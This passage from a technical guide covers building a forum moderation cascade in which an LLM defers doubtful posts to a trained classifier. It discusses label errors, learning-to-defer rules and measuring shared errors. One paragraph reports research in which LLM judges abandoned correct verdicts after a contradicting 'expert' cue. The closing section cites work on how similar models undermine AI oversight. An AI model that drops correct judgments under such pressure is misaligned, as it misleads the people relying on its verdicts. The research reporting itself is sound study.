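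The first repair, having people correct the labels that the LLM gave with low confidence, leaves its confident errors in the training data. A cascade that defers only uncertain verdicts has the same weakness. Varying the prompt exposes some confident errors, because an LLM can confidently give different answers under different prompts. But Simhi and colleagues found that some confident errors recur when the prompt changes, and this method won't expose those.

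The first repair may work better in a cascade than it did in Lu and Smith's tests. They tested their classifiers on all kinds of items, whereas the forum's classifier decides only the deferred posts, which resemble the ones that would receive gold labels. The LLM's confident errors would still do damage, because the classifier would apply what it learned from them to doubtful posts too.

Changing the training method has helped less than changing the labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues designed training rules that skip labels that seem wrong. With DistilBERT, a small encoder, these rules raised average F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points, but clean labels would have raised it by 11 to 17. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) proposes training on the LLM's two most likely labels rather than only the top one, and proves that the classifier can then reach the right label under weaker conditions. This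 could work if the forum's labels distinguish "offers cheating software" from "links to cheating software". With only "violates" and "does not violate", the top two labels are the same for every post, so the classifier can't learn anything from them.

The safest remedy is to train the second-stage classifier only on gold labels. An operator who buys a ready-made decision model can't be sure this was done, since the developer may have trained it on LLM-generated labels.

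### The LLM's verdict as an input

A classifier can learn a lot from an LLM's own signals. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained small classifiers to predict whether an LLM's answer was hallucinated. The inputs were confidence scores for the answer, including stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement with ten further samples. The training labels recorded whether the answer was correct.

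The best combination of scores had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 pairings of an LLM with a dataset. The gains were mostly modest, such as a rise from 0.861 to 0.902 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of mathematics problems. Simple methods such as logistic regression often needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers. When Chauhan and colleagues applied a combination to a related dataset, it lost at most 0.03 AUROC. Scores computed from the LLM's output were nearly enough on their own, and a combination without any token probabilities beat the best single score in 19 of 20 cases.

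These classifiers estimate whether the LLM is right without reading the question, so they can't catch an error for which every score is high. A combined score is therefore most useful as a better confidence score for deciding which posts to defer, but it can't replace a second stage that reads the post.

The operator could still give the second stage both the post and the LLM's verdict. The danger is that copying the verdict is an easy way to get most training examples right. How far a classifier should trust the verdict depends on the LLM's accuracy, *a*. Suppose the LLM is equally accurate on violations and harmless posts, and its mistakes are unrelated to whatever might mislead the classifier in the text. After a verdict of "violates", the best estimate is then:

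**odds of a violation = odds from the text alone × a / (1 − a)**

If the verdict is "does not violate", the last factor is inverted. The verdict therefore decides the label whenever the text alone gives a probability between 1 − *a* and *a*.

In the running example, the LLM is right on 85% of all posts. A classifier trained on a random sample of posts would learn to accept the LLM's verdict unless the text alone made the opposite label at least 85% likely. But the LLM is right on only 67% of the 3,000 deferred posts, so the classifier should overrule it much more often there. Training on deferred posts would correct this, and adding the LLM's confidence as another input might too. If the same words tend to mislead both models, even treating the verdict as 67% reliable gives it too much weight.

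Research on LLM judges also suggests that an earlier verdict has the most influence on doubtful items. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites one study in which LLM judges shifted their scores towards an item's existing score, and another in which earlier conversation influenced them most when they were uncertain. Decision models differ widely in how easily they are swayed. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which added distracting cues to prompts, the odds of a changed verdict were about six times as high for Solar Decide as for Tev1 4B, other things being equal.

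The LLM's explanation may be an even riskier input than its verdict. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had one model finish solutions that another had begun badly. As the borrowed part grew longer, the share of correct answers fell from 82% to 29%, and the share ending in the other model's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. When the researchers asked the model to point out mistakes instead, 73% to 81% of those it flagged were real, and this share hardly changed as the model's chances of reaching the right answer fell. A trained classifier doesn't continue an argument, so these numbers don't apply to it directly. They are still a reason to check the explanation, as in the search for quoted clauses, and to keep it out of the classifier's input.

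### A proposed check: flip the verdict

An operator who does supply the verdict can test how much the classifier depends on it. The following check is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Take gold-labelled posts that the LLM would defer and that the classifier hasn't trained on.
2. Run the classifier on each post with the LLM's real verdict and record the label.
3. Reverse the verdict, leave the post unchanged and run the classifier again.
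4. Count how often the label changes to follow the reversed verdict.

A classifier that ignores the verdict scores 0%, and one that copies it scores 100%. It is reasonable for the classifier to follow the verdict sometimes, because the verdict is evidence, and the formula above gives a rough benchmark for how often. If the LLM is right on 67% of deferred posts, the verdict should determine the classifier's answer only on posts where a classifier trained on the text alone gives a probability between 33% and 67%.

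If 150 of 600 test posts fall in that range, the classifier's label should follow the reversed verdict on about 25% of the test posts. If it does so on 420 (70%), the classifier is mostly repeating the LLM, and the operator should retrain it without the verdict or with more deferred posts.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) ran a similar experiment on LLM judges, adding a cue, supposedly from an expert, that contradicted each judge's original verdict. On one set of 82 items, Claude Opus 4.7 had been right 61 times, and the cue made it change 29 of those verdicts to wrong ones. The cue also led it to correct 15 of its 21 wrong verdicts. With a deliberately weak cue, four judges lost an average of 11% of their right verdicts across five datasets. The forum's operator should likewise count the two kinds of change separately, to see whether the classifier is abandoning right labels for false verdicts.

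If the classifier also receives the LLM's probability of a violation, the operator has to reverse that too, for instance by changing 0.64 to 0.36, so that the inputs don't contradict each other. The check also doesn't reveal errors that the classifier learned from LLM-written labels, because a classifier that reads only the post scores 0% even if it repeats all the LLM's mistakes.

A low score also doesn't prove that the verdict is useful. To find out, the operator can train a second classifier on the same gold labels, without the verdict as an input, and compare the two classifiers on deferred posts. If the verdict doesn't reduce errors on those posts, leaving it out is safer.

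### Training posts chosen by the LLM

Operators often use an LLM to clean a training set, which can pass on the LLM's errors even when it seems to remove them. In a procedure Khan and Misri describe, an LLM wrote each message to fit an intended label, then labelled the message without seeing that label. The message stayed in the data only if the two labels matched. This removes careless mistakes, but an LLM that treats the imaginary clause as real will apply it both times, so the labels will match and the wrong example will stay in the data.

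The procedure also tends to discard hard messages, because an LLM labels them inconsistently. These are probably the messages most similar to the posts that a cascade defers. Keeping only the LLM's high-confidence verdicts has the same effect. The resulting classifier is trained on easy posts but then used only on difficult ones.

Even if every label is correct, the way posts are selected for labelling can harm the classifier. Many forums have reliable labels only for posts that a moderator reviewed. If moderators review only what the LLM flags, the training data will contain the LLM's false alarms but none of the violations it missed. The LLM had low confidence in some of those missed cases, so similar posts will be routed to the classifier, which will have seen no examples of them in training.

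The remedy is to draw some training posts at random from everything members write and have people label them without seeing the LLM's verdict. A labeller who has just read "violates the rule, 95%" may well agree too readily, and the gold labels will then contain the LLM's errors.

### How many gold labels, and for which posts

Pangakis and Wolken found that BERT's median F1 rose from 0.34 with 250 human labels to 0.62 with 1,000. In Khan and Misri's tests, Laya classified 69.4% of messages correctly before any extra training, 74.3% after training on 143 examples, 79.8% with 564, 84.8% with 1,413 and 86.9% with all 2,818. A thousand gold labels is therefore a sensible first target, though labels for long posts and difficult rules would cost more than the $187 Pangakis and Wolken estimated.

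The number of labelled examples needed depends heavily on the task. To come within 5 points of its final accuracy, Laya needed about 2 examples per option on its easiest questions and about 66 on messages in several languages. Khan and Misri's figures are probably too low for real posts, because the same LLM wrote the training and test messages. The operator can train on a quarter, a half and all of the available labels, and buy more only if accuracy is still rising.

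The choice of posts to label matters as much as the number. If the LLM defers 30% of posts, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 300 deferred ones. The operator could instead run the LLM on 10,000 posts first and draw most of the sample from the roughly 3,000 it would defer. The sample should still include some posts the LLM would not defer. These show the classifier what ordinary posts look like, and it will need them if the operator later raises the threshold or adds another trigger for deferral.

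The test set also needs enough deferred posts to measure the classifier's error rate on them. With 300 deferred test posts, a measured error rate of 25% has a margin of about 5 points either way. That margin is small enough to show an improvement on the LLM's 33%, but it would be too large if the LLM's error rate were 29%.

People have to label the test set even if an LLM wrote some of the training labels. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) trained a safety classifier on another model's labels but did not use that model to label the benchmark, because the scores would then have measured agreement with that model. A classifier that copied all of the forum LLM's verdicts, including the wrong ones, would score 100% on a test set labelled by that LLM.

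People also find the deferred posts hard to label, so the human labels need checking. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the LLM's instructions to two people who didn't help write the gold labels, and using their errors to estimate how ambiguous the task is. If they often disagree with the gold labels on deferred posts, the forum's rule is probably unclear, and rewriting it may help more than labelling another thousand posts.

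## Writing the deferral rule

So far, the cascade has deferred a post whenever the LLM's confidence fell below a threshold. That rule doesn't account for the classifier, which may be reliable on some of the deferred posts and little better than chance on others. A better rule compares how reliable the two models are on each post.

### The best possible rule

Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the best rule from the same sum of errors that the accounting rule uses. For a given post, let *a* be the chance that the LLM's verdict is right and *b* the chance that the classifier's label is right. Keeping the post adds 1 − *a* expected errors. Deferring it adds 1 − *b*, plus a cost *c* for calling the classifier, expressed in errors. The total for the cascade is then:

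**total = the LLM's errors on all posts + the sum of (a − b + c) over the deferred posts**

The rule can't change the LLM's errors on all posts, so the total is lowest when the cascade defers exactly those posts for which *a* − *b* + *c* is negative:

**defer if b − a > c**

If *c* is 0.02, the operator would accept up to 50 classifier calls to avoid one error. Jitkrittum and colleagues need this term because their second model is more expensive, and a tighter limit on the share of deferred items has the same effect as a higher *c*. The forum's classifier costs almost nothing to run, so the operator could set *c* to zero and always use the model that is more likely to be right. A value slightly above zero might still make sense, because a deferred post loses the LLM's written reasons.

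When *c* is zero, sending a post to the wrong model increases the expected number of errors by the difference between *a* and *b*. The increase is 0.02 if the two chances are 0.70 and 0.72, and 0.40 if they are 0.90 and 0.50. The rule therefore has to be accurate mainly on posts where the two chances differ a lot.

In practice, nobody knows *a* and *b* for an individual post. A confidence threshold uses the LLM's confidence as an estimate of *a* and ignores *b*.

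### When the LLM's confidence is enough

Ignoring *b* does no harm if sorting the posts by *a* gives the same order as sorting them by *a* − *b*. The two orders match when the classifier is equally reliable on every post. If *b* is always 0.9, the gain from deferring a post is 0.9 − *a*, which is largest where the LLM is least likely to be right. Jitkrittum and colleagues confirmed this on images of handwritten digits, where a plain confidence threshold did about as well as more elaborate rules when the second model was highly accurate. Chow's rule, from 1970, covers the special case where the second stage never makes a mistake.

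The posts on which the LLM is least confident are still the best ones to defer when the classifier's reliability also varies, as long as it varies less than the LLM's. Suppose the LLM's chance of being right falls from 0.90 on easy posts to 0.60 on hard ones, where its confidence is lowest, while the classifier's falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Deferral then improves the chance of a correct verdict by 0.05 on easy posts and by 0.25 on hard ones.

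The order changes when the classifier does badly on some of the posts that the LLM is unsure about:

| Post | LLM's chance of being right | Classifier's chance of being right | Gain from deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke in new slang | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Complaint about an opponent | 0.65 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| Advertisement with a link | 0.80 | 0.97 | +0.17 |

A threshold of 0.7 defers the joke and the complaint. The best rule defers the complaint and the advertisement, and leaves the joke with the LLM. No threshold can produce this result, because the joke has the lowest confidence of the three, so any threshold that defers either of the others also defers the joke.

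Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three conditions that can upset the order in this way: a second model that is good at only some items, noisy labels, and data that has changed since training. They tested each with pairs of image classifiers. All three could affect the forum's cascade.

### Posts outside the classifier's speciality

Jitkrittum and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, 119 of which are kinds of dog. The first model was a small network trained on all the categories, and the second was a larger network made into a dog specialist by training it on every dog picture but only a fraction of the others. They compared two deferral rules, one that set a threshold on the first model's confidence and one that subtracted the first model's confidence from the second's.

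When the second model had trained on all the pictures, the two rules did about equally well. When it had trained on only 4% or 2% of the non-dog pictures, the threshold rule still sent it non-dog pictures, which the second model classified badly. The rule that used both confidences was clearly more accurate because it deferred mainly pictures of dogs.

A classifier trained on a forum's past posts is a specialist too. It may be excellent on English complaints about opponents, which fill its training set, and poor on posts in Portuguese or offers disguised as jokes. In the hydropower study, BERT likewise failed on categories without training examples. An LLM may well be unsure about a Portuguese post, but the classifier won't necessarily judge it better.

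The classifier's confidence doesn't reliably show whether a post falls within its speciality. In a more extreme version of the experiment, the second model was trained only on dogs, and it was often highly confident about pictures of other things. A network that can only answer with dog breeds has to divide its probability among them, and may assign nearly all of it to one breed. Likewise, the forum's classifier can only answer "violates" or "does not violate", even if a post resembles nothing in its training data.

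### Posts that people dispute

In their experiment on noisy labels, Jitkrittum and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. They assigned random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 categories and trained both models on this data. The first model had low confidence in those categories, so a confidence threshold deferred their images to the second model, which could do no better. Rules that took the second model into account learned to leave such images with the first model and defer others instead. The same happened on another image collection, in which 60% of the labels were wrong.

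The forum's counterpart is a post on which reasonable moderators disagree. If half of them would call it a violation, neither model can match a randomly chosen moderator more than about half the time. LLMs tend to have trouble with such texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 LLMs with human labellers. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the LLMs matched a third person's label on 89% of the texts that two other people had labelled the same way, and on 66% of the texts those two had labelled differently.

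That comparison measured agreement rather than confidence. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that in content moderation, models' uncertainty doesn't fully match human disagreement. The deferred posts are therefore likely to include both posts that people disagree about and posts that are clear to people but not to the LLM, and a better classifier can help only with the second kind.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, proposes a way to separate disagreement among people from uncertainty due to having few labels. The method counts an LLM's prediction of how people would vote as a handful of human labels, then adds the real labels collected so far. Suppose the LLM predicts an even split on two posts, and each prediction counts as five labels. One post has no human labels, and the other has ten, split five to five. The best estimate is 50% for both,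 so an ordinary uncertainty score ranks them equally. But the first estimate has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, and the second about 13. The second post is more clearly disputed, and we would learn less from another label on it.

Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people according to whether one sentence follows from the other. When the system sent the top tenth of items for more human labels, ranking them by the LLM's ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so most of the benefit came from counting labels.

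A new forum post has no human labels, so the method would have to estimate how far to trust the LLM on each post, for instance from its similarity to posts that people have already labelled. On ChaosNLI this estimate was almost the same for every item, so the experiment hardly tested that part of the method. The LLM's stated confidence would not have been a good substitute. When Lail asked an LLM to predict the rolls of imaginary dice, its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die, and 15 when a detailed description made its predictions almost perfect.

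Disputed posts do less harm in this safeguard than in a cascade whose second model needs a lot of compute. If both models have a 50% chance of being right about a post, deferring it adds no errors and wastes only the little compute the classifier uses. The main problem for the operator is that neither model can settle the question, so a moderator should decide the post.

### Posts that have changed since training

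In the third experiment, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained both models on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. Either 50 or 25 of the categories had 500 training images each, and the rest had 50. The test set had equal numbers from every category, so the rare categories made up a larger share of it than of the training data. The larger second model classified these categories more accurately than the first. A rule trained to predict the gain from deferral learned this, sent the second model more images from the rare categories, and outperformed the confidence threshold.

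On the forum, the LLM could easily be more accurate than the classifier on the posts it is unsure about. Suppose a new game comes out and members start trading cheats for it under names that didn't exist when the operator trained the classifier. The LLM's confidence falls, so more of these posts go to the classifier, which had no examples of them in its training data. The LLM can at least apply the written rule and draw on a broad knowledge of how people advertise things. In the Gemini study, when attacks were rewritten as stories, the small probe missed twice as many as the LLM did. A confidence threshold would then send the new posts to the less accurate model.

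### Deferring only familiar posts

Recall that the LLM defers 3,000 of the forum's 10,000 posts and is wrong on 1,000 of them. The classifier is wrong on 700, so the cascade makes 1,200 errors, including the 500 confident ones. Now suppose that 2,000 of the deferred posts resemble the classifier's training data and 1,000 don't:

| Deferred posts | Number | LLM right | Classifier right | Gain from using the classifier |
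|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,800 | +500 |
| Unfamiliar | 1,000 | 700 | 500 | −200 |
| All | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,300 | +300 |

Deferring only the familiar posts gains 500 correct labels, compared with 300 from deferring all 3,000. This reduces the cascade's total errors from 1,200 to 1,000 without improving either model. The remaining errors are 500 in the LLM's confident verdicts, 200 by the classifier on familiar posts and 300 by the LLM on unfamiliar ones.

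The LLM's confidence could hardly have separated familiar posts from unfamiliar ones, since the LLM is right on 65% of the familiar posts and 70% of the unfamiliar ones. A lower threshold would return some posts of both kinds to the LLM. The rule needs a measure of familiarity, such as how closely a post resembles the nearest posts in the training set, which language it is in, or whether it mentions a game released after training.

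Such a measure will make mistakes. Suppose it recognises 80% of the unfamiliar posts but marks 10% of the familiar ones as unfamiliar, and the models' accuracy within each group stays the same. The cascade then makes 1,090 errors, which still achieves a little over half of the possible improvement.

The best rule would also defer posts on which the LLM is confident but the classifier is more likely to be right. Suppose 1,000 of the 7,000 kept posts contain links, and the LLM is right on 880 of these while the classifier would be right on 950. Deferring these 1,000 posts would remove 70 more errors.

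### Training a rule to predict the gain

The operator can write such conditions by hand or train a small model to find them. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained small networks on gold-labelled items that neither of the main models had used in training. In the simplest version, the network learns to predict a score for each item:

- +1 if only the second model is right,
- −1 if only the first model is right,
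- 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

The average score for similar items estimates *b* − *a*, so the cascade defers an item when its predicted score exceeds *c*. Another version predicts the difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct label. A third predicts only the second model's confidence, which the dog experiment shows can be misleading.

These networks received only the first model's ten highest probabilities, the entropy of all its probabilities and its chosen label. That can be enough with 1,000 image categories, because a label such as "beagle" suggests that the picture belongs with the dog specialist. The forum has only two labels, so the LLM's output amounts to a verdict and one probability. Familiar and unfamiliar posts can easily have the same verdict and probability, and training can't teach the rule to tell them apart unless it also receives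 information about the post.

The rule can also receive the classifier's output. Jitkrittum and colleagues exclude this option because calling an expensive second model on every item would defeat the purpose of a cascade. But running the classifier on every forum post adds less than 3% to the cost at the prices quoted earlier. The rule can then learn from gold labels where the classifier's confidence is reliable.

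Having only two labels also makes the training data cheaper. If the LLM and the classifier agree on a post, they are either both right or both wrong, so the score is 0 whatever the gold label is. The operator can therefore run both models on thousands of unlabelled posts and pay people to label only the posts on which the models disagree. In the running example, the classifier corrects 600 of the LLM's verdicts and overturns 300 right ones, so people would need to label 900 of the 3,000 deferred posts. Each label shows which model to trust on that kind of post. Disagreement between the models becomes useful with a trained rule, because the classifier's label no longer always replaces the LLM's.

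The operator should not fit the deferral rule on posts that the classifier was trained on. The classifier will look more accurate on those posts than it is on new ones, so the rule will defer to it too often.

A small network can also memorise its training data. In one version of the dog experiment, the second model had trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures, which made its errors harder to predict. A rule with two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units, fitted its training examples well but did poorly on new images, even though Jitkrittum and colleagues had up to 10,000 held-out images to train it on. With several hundred labelled posts, the forum's operator should begin with something simpler, such as separate thresholds for familiar and unfamiliar posts. If nothing predicts where the classifier fails, a trained rule will do no better than deferring on the LLM's confidence alone.

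### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a field of machine learning that studies when an automatic classifier should hand a decision to an expert, usually a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the field to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the best rule compares the classifier's chance of being right with the expert's. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe their later result as a simple generalisation of this rule that adds the cost *c*.

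In the original problem, the expert is fixed, and the designer trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. Learning only the rule, when both models already exist, is called post-hoc or two-stage learning to defer, terms that *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) explains. The forum's case falls between these two, because its LLM is fixed, like the expert, but the operator can still change the classifier. Here the LLM defers to the classifier, which reverses the usual order, but the order doesn't affect a rule that compares two probabilities with no penalty for deferring.

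Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, point out that a classifier trained separately from the deferral rule learns from all kinds of items, even if the cascade will send it only a few kinds. They cite several experiments in which training the classifier and the rule together gave better accuracy from the same number of examples, because each classifier could specialise in the items it would receive. They also prove that their training method leads to the best combination of classifiers and rule, given enough data and sufficiently flexible models. The forum could approximate joint training simply by training the classifier, fitting the rule, and then retraining the classifier with extra weight on the posts the rule sends it.

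This makes the classifier even more specialized, so the rule must avoid sending it other posts. A rule fitted to the current pair of models may also defer the wrong posts if the LLM's provider releases a new version or the operator retrains the classifier. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that the traditional theory assumes an expert whose abilities stay the same.

The operator also needs labels for posts of every kind. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system learns from human answers, which it receives only for the items it defers. A forum whose moderators review only deferred posts has the same gap in its data, so the operator would never discover a group of posts that the LLM did not defer but on which the classifier is more accurate.

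### A language-model cascade with a yes-or-no task

All the experiments by Jitkrittum and colleagues used images, so trained rules may not help as much with text. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, judge that these rules improved little on ordinary confidence even with images. That is fair for the standard datasets, where Jitkrittum and colleagues also saw little or no gain. The benefit appeared when they introduced one of the three problems.

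Warren and Dras built a cascade from two sizes of Llama 2, an open-weight LLM from 2023, and trained a random forest to predict when the small model would be wrong and the large one right. One input was a set of signals from the small model's internal layers. The other was an estimate of the large model's confidence, which a tiny additional model made from the question alone. The table gives the cascade's accuracy averaged over all deferral rates, for a test of multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) and a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages (BoolQ):

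| Deferral rule | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.9% | 76.4% |
| Small model's ordinary confidence | 54.1% | 77.6% |
| Small model's internal signals | 54.4% | 78.9% |
| Internal signals and estimated confidence of the large model | 55.4% | 78.4% |
| Internal signals and actual confidence of the large model | 55.9% | 78.3% |

Giving the rule information about the large model helped on MMLU but not on the yes-or-no questions, even when that information included the large model's real confidence. It may also fail to help on the forum, whose verdicts have two possible values too. Warren and Dras suggest that confidence is less informative on such questions because it can't fall below 50%. Their two models were also closely related, so the larger one had no obvious speciality that a rule could use. A classifier trained on one forum's posts differs much more from an LLM, so information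 about the classifier may improve the rule more.

Small differences in these averages can still mean many fewer calls. On BoolQ, the full method was more accurate when deferring 15% of the questions than ordinary confidence was when deferring 40%, which reduced computation by 42.5%. On the forum, where the second model is the one that takes less compute, only the change in accuracy would matter.

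### When both models find the same items hard

A confidence score can be excellent at finding the LLM's errors and still be a poor guide to deferral. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows why with an identity that holds for any two-model cascade. It compares deferring the least confident items with deferring the same number at random, and averages the difference in accuracy over every possible share of deferred items:

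**average gain = G(first model) − G(second model)**

**G = p × (1 − p) × (AUROC − 0.5)**

For the first model, *p* is its accuracy, and the AUROC measures how well its confidence separates its correct answers from its errors. For the second model, *p* is its accuracy on all items, and the AUROC measures how well the *first* model's confidence separates the second model's correct answers from its errors.

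To prove this, Bouchard ranks each item from 0 to 1 by the first model's confidence and scores each model's answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Deferring an item changes the number of right answers by the second model's score minus the first's. Averaged over all deferral rates, the advantage over random deferral equals the covariance of the rank with the first model's score, minus its covariance with the second's. Each covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*)(AUROC − 0.5), where *p* is that model's accuracy and AUROC measures how well the rank separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

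Suppose the forum's LLM is right on 85% of all posts and the classifier would be right on 90%. The LLM's confidence has an AUROC of 0.80, so its *G* is 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.30, or 3.8 percentage points. If that confidence has no relation to the classifier's errors, the second AUROC is 0.5 and the average gain is the full 3.8 points. If the classifier tends to fail where the LLM is unsure, the gain falls to 1.6 points at a second AUROC of 0.75 and to 0.2 points at 0.90. The usual AUROC is 0.80 in all three cases, so an operator who looks only at that number can't tell them apart.

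Bouchard measured both AUROCs in cascades of real LLMs. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, one score had an AUROC of 0.748 for the first model's errors and 0.726 for the second's, and the average gain was 0.3 points. On MMLU, the same kind of score was worse at finding the first model's errors, with an AUROC of 0.669, but it was more useful for deferral, with a gain of 1.4 points. Its AUROC for the second model's errors was only 0.599 there, though the models' accuracies also differed.

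In a simulation, Bouchard held the usual AUROC at 0.9 and changed what the confidence reflected. At first it depended only on whether the model itself was right. He then mixed in the difficulty of the question, measured by how many of the other seven models in the experiment got it wrong. The table gives the average gain over random deferral for two-model cascades, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Own correctness only | Half difficulty | Largest feasible share of difficulty |
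|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| TriviaQA | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| MATH | 2.9 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 0.7 | −1.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.3 | 2.5 | −0.1 |

On three of the benchmarks, deferring by confidence became worse on average than deferring at random, although the confidence score was still very good at identifying the first model's errors. The rule was deferring questions that the second model couldn't answer either. These figures come from one set of simulated scores, and the selected pairs of models could differ between columns. They also average over all deferral rates, including impractical ones.

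All these cascades passed questions from one LLM to another. A trained classifier might share fewer of the first LLM's difficulties than a second LLM would, but the operator can find out only by measuring where the classifier and the LLM each fail.

### How much a second model adds

Bouchard also tested cascades with eight LLMs, five benchmarks and nine confidence scores. Two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and improved it by at most 0.43 points in the others.

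The forum's operator shouldn't expect gains of that size. When the budget is too small to run the best model on every question, a cascade can still run it on some of them, which helps even if the cascade picks them at random. The largest gain, 8.2 points, was on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but the seven scores that estimated only the first model's confidence were no better than chance there at identifying questions the next model would correct. With the score that produced the 8.2-point gain, choosing questions by confidence instead of at random added only 1.2 points on average. The forum can already afford to run both of its models on every post, so a cascade has to beat the better of the two on accuracy alone.

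The results for further stages suggest that adding another LLM behind the classifier would rarely be worthwhile. In the simulations with an AUROC of 0.9, a third model raised accuracy by 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks when confidence reflected only the model's own correctness. When confidence reflected as much shared difficulty as possible, the third model slightly lowered accuracy on all of them. These experiments didn't include a moderator, which would be a different kind of third stage.

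### Confidence-trained and benefit-trained scores

Four of the nine scores came from small trained models, which allow a direct test of whether a rule should predict the gain from deferral. Two predicted whether the current model's answer was right (confidence-trained). The other two predicted the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one (benefit-trained). Each pair had one version that used the current model's token probabilities and one that used embeddings, which are numerical representations of the question and the answer. The table shows the gain of two-model cascades over the best affordable single model, in percentage points:

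| Benchmark | Best untrained score | Token probabilities, confidence-trained | Token probabilities, benefit-trained | Embeddings, confidence-trained | Embeddings, benefit-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 6.50 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.81 | 2.44 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.09 | 5.98 | 6.48 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

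Predicting the benefit added at most 0.58 points with token probabilities, but with embeddings it added between 1.33 and 2.67 points on four of the five benchmarks and nothing on MMLU. This is probably because the current model's token probabilities contain little information about the next model, while the text of a question can indicate which model will handle it better. The forum's rule should therefore use information about the post as well as the LLM's probability.

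The benefit-trained embeddings gave the best result on three benchmarks, but an untrained score did better on the other two. The table slightly overstates how well the untrained scores would do in practice, because it shows the best of five on each benchmark, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which one to use. Even so, a plain threshold on the LLM's token probability is hard to beat by much. It also needs far fewer labels, because a benefit-trained score requires gold-labelled items that both models have answered. Bouchard used about 1,000 of these for most benchmarks and about 530 for LiveCodeBench.

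The forum's operator could therefore start with the plain threshold and use a few hundred labelled disagreements to look for groups of posts on which the classifier makes more errors than the LLM. If the unfamiliar posts are such a group, one extra condition will stop the rule from sending them to the classifier. A trained rule is worth the extra labels only if it makes fewer errors than the simple one on posts that the operator didn't use to fit either rule.

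## Checking that the classifier is right where the LLM is wrong

Two models can be accurate overall and still fail on the same posts. To check whether the classifier shares the LLM's errors, the operator can run both on gold-labelled posts and compare their mistakes. These should be posts that the LLM would defer and that the classifier wasn't trained on.

### Corrected and repeated errors

In the running example, the LLM is wrong on 1,000 of the 3,000 deferred posts. The classifier corrects 600 of those errors and repeats the other 400. It also overturns 300 of the LLM's 2,000 correct verdicts.

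Whether a repeat share of 40% is high depends on how often the classifier is wrong anyway. Rao and Callison-Burch calculate the share to expect from independent errors by looking at how often a model gives the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same gold label. The forum has only one rule, so its operator can do this in three steps:

1. Divide the deferred test posts into harmless posts and violations, according to their gold labels.
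2. Find the classifier's error rate in each group.
3. Multiply each rate by the number of LLM errors in that group, and add the results.

| Gold label | Deferred posts | LLM wrong | Classifier wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2,000 | 700 | 400 | 260 | 700 × 20% = 140 |
| Violation | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 140 | 300 × 30% = 90 |
| All | 3,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 400 | 230 |

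If the errors were independent, the repeat share would be 23%, so the two models fail together considerably more often than by chance. In a small test set, the operator should exclude each post when calculating the error rate that applies to it, as Rao and Callison-Burch do. Otherwise, each shared error slightly raises the baseline it is compared against.

The division by gold label matters because two models can be biased toward the same verdict even if no particular posts are hard for both. Suppose each model wrongly flags a random 40% of 500 harmless posts and catches all 500 violations. Each is wrong on 200 of the 1,000 posts, and both are wrong on about 80. A baseline that used the overall error rate of 20% would predict only 40 shared errors, so the operator might wrongly conclude that certain posts are hard for both models.

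The baseline helps the operator choose a remedy, though it doesn't change how many errors the cascade makes. If the repeat share is close to the baseline, more training labels may be enough to improve the classifier. If it is far above, the operator should read the posts that both models got wrong and look for features those posts share.

A low repeat share is not a goal in itself. A coin toss would repeat half of the LLM's errors, which matches its baseline, but it would correct 500 wrong verdicts and overturn 1,000 right ones.

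For a single number, the operator can use error consistency, a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, take as their starting point. It counts how often two models are both right or both wrong, and compares that with what their accuracies, *a*₁ and *a*₂, would produce by chance:

**expected overlap = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)**

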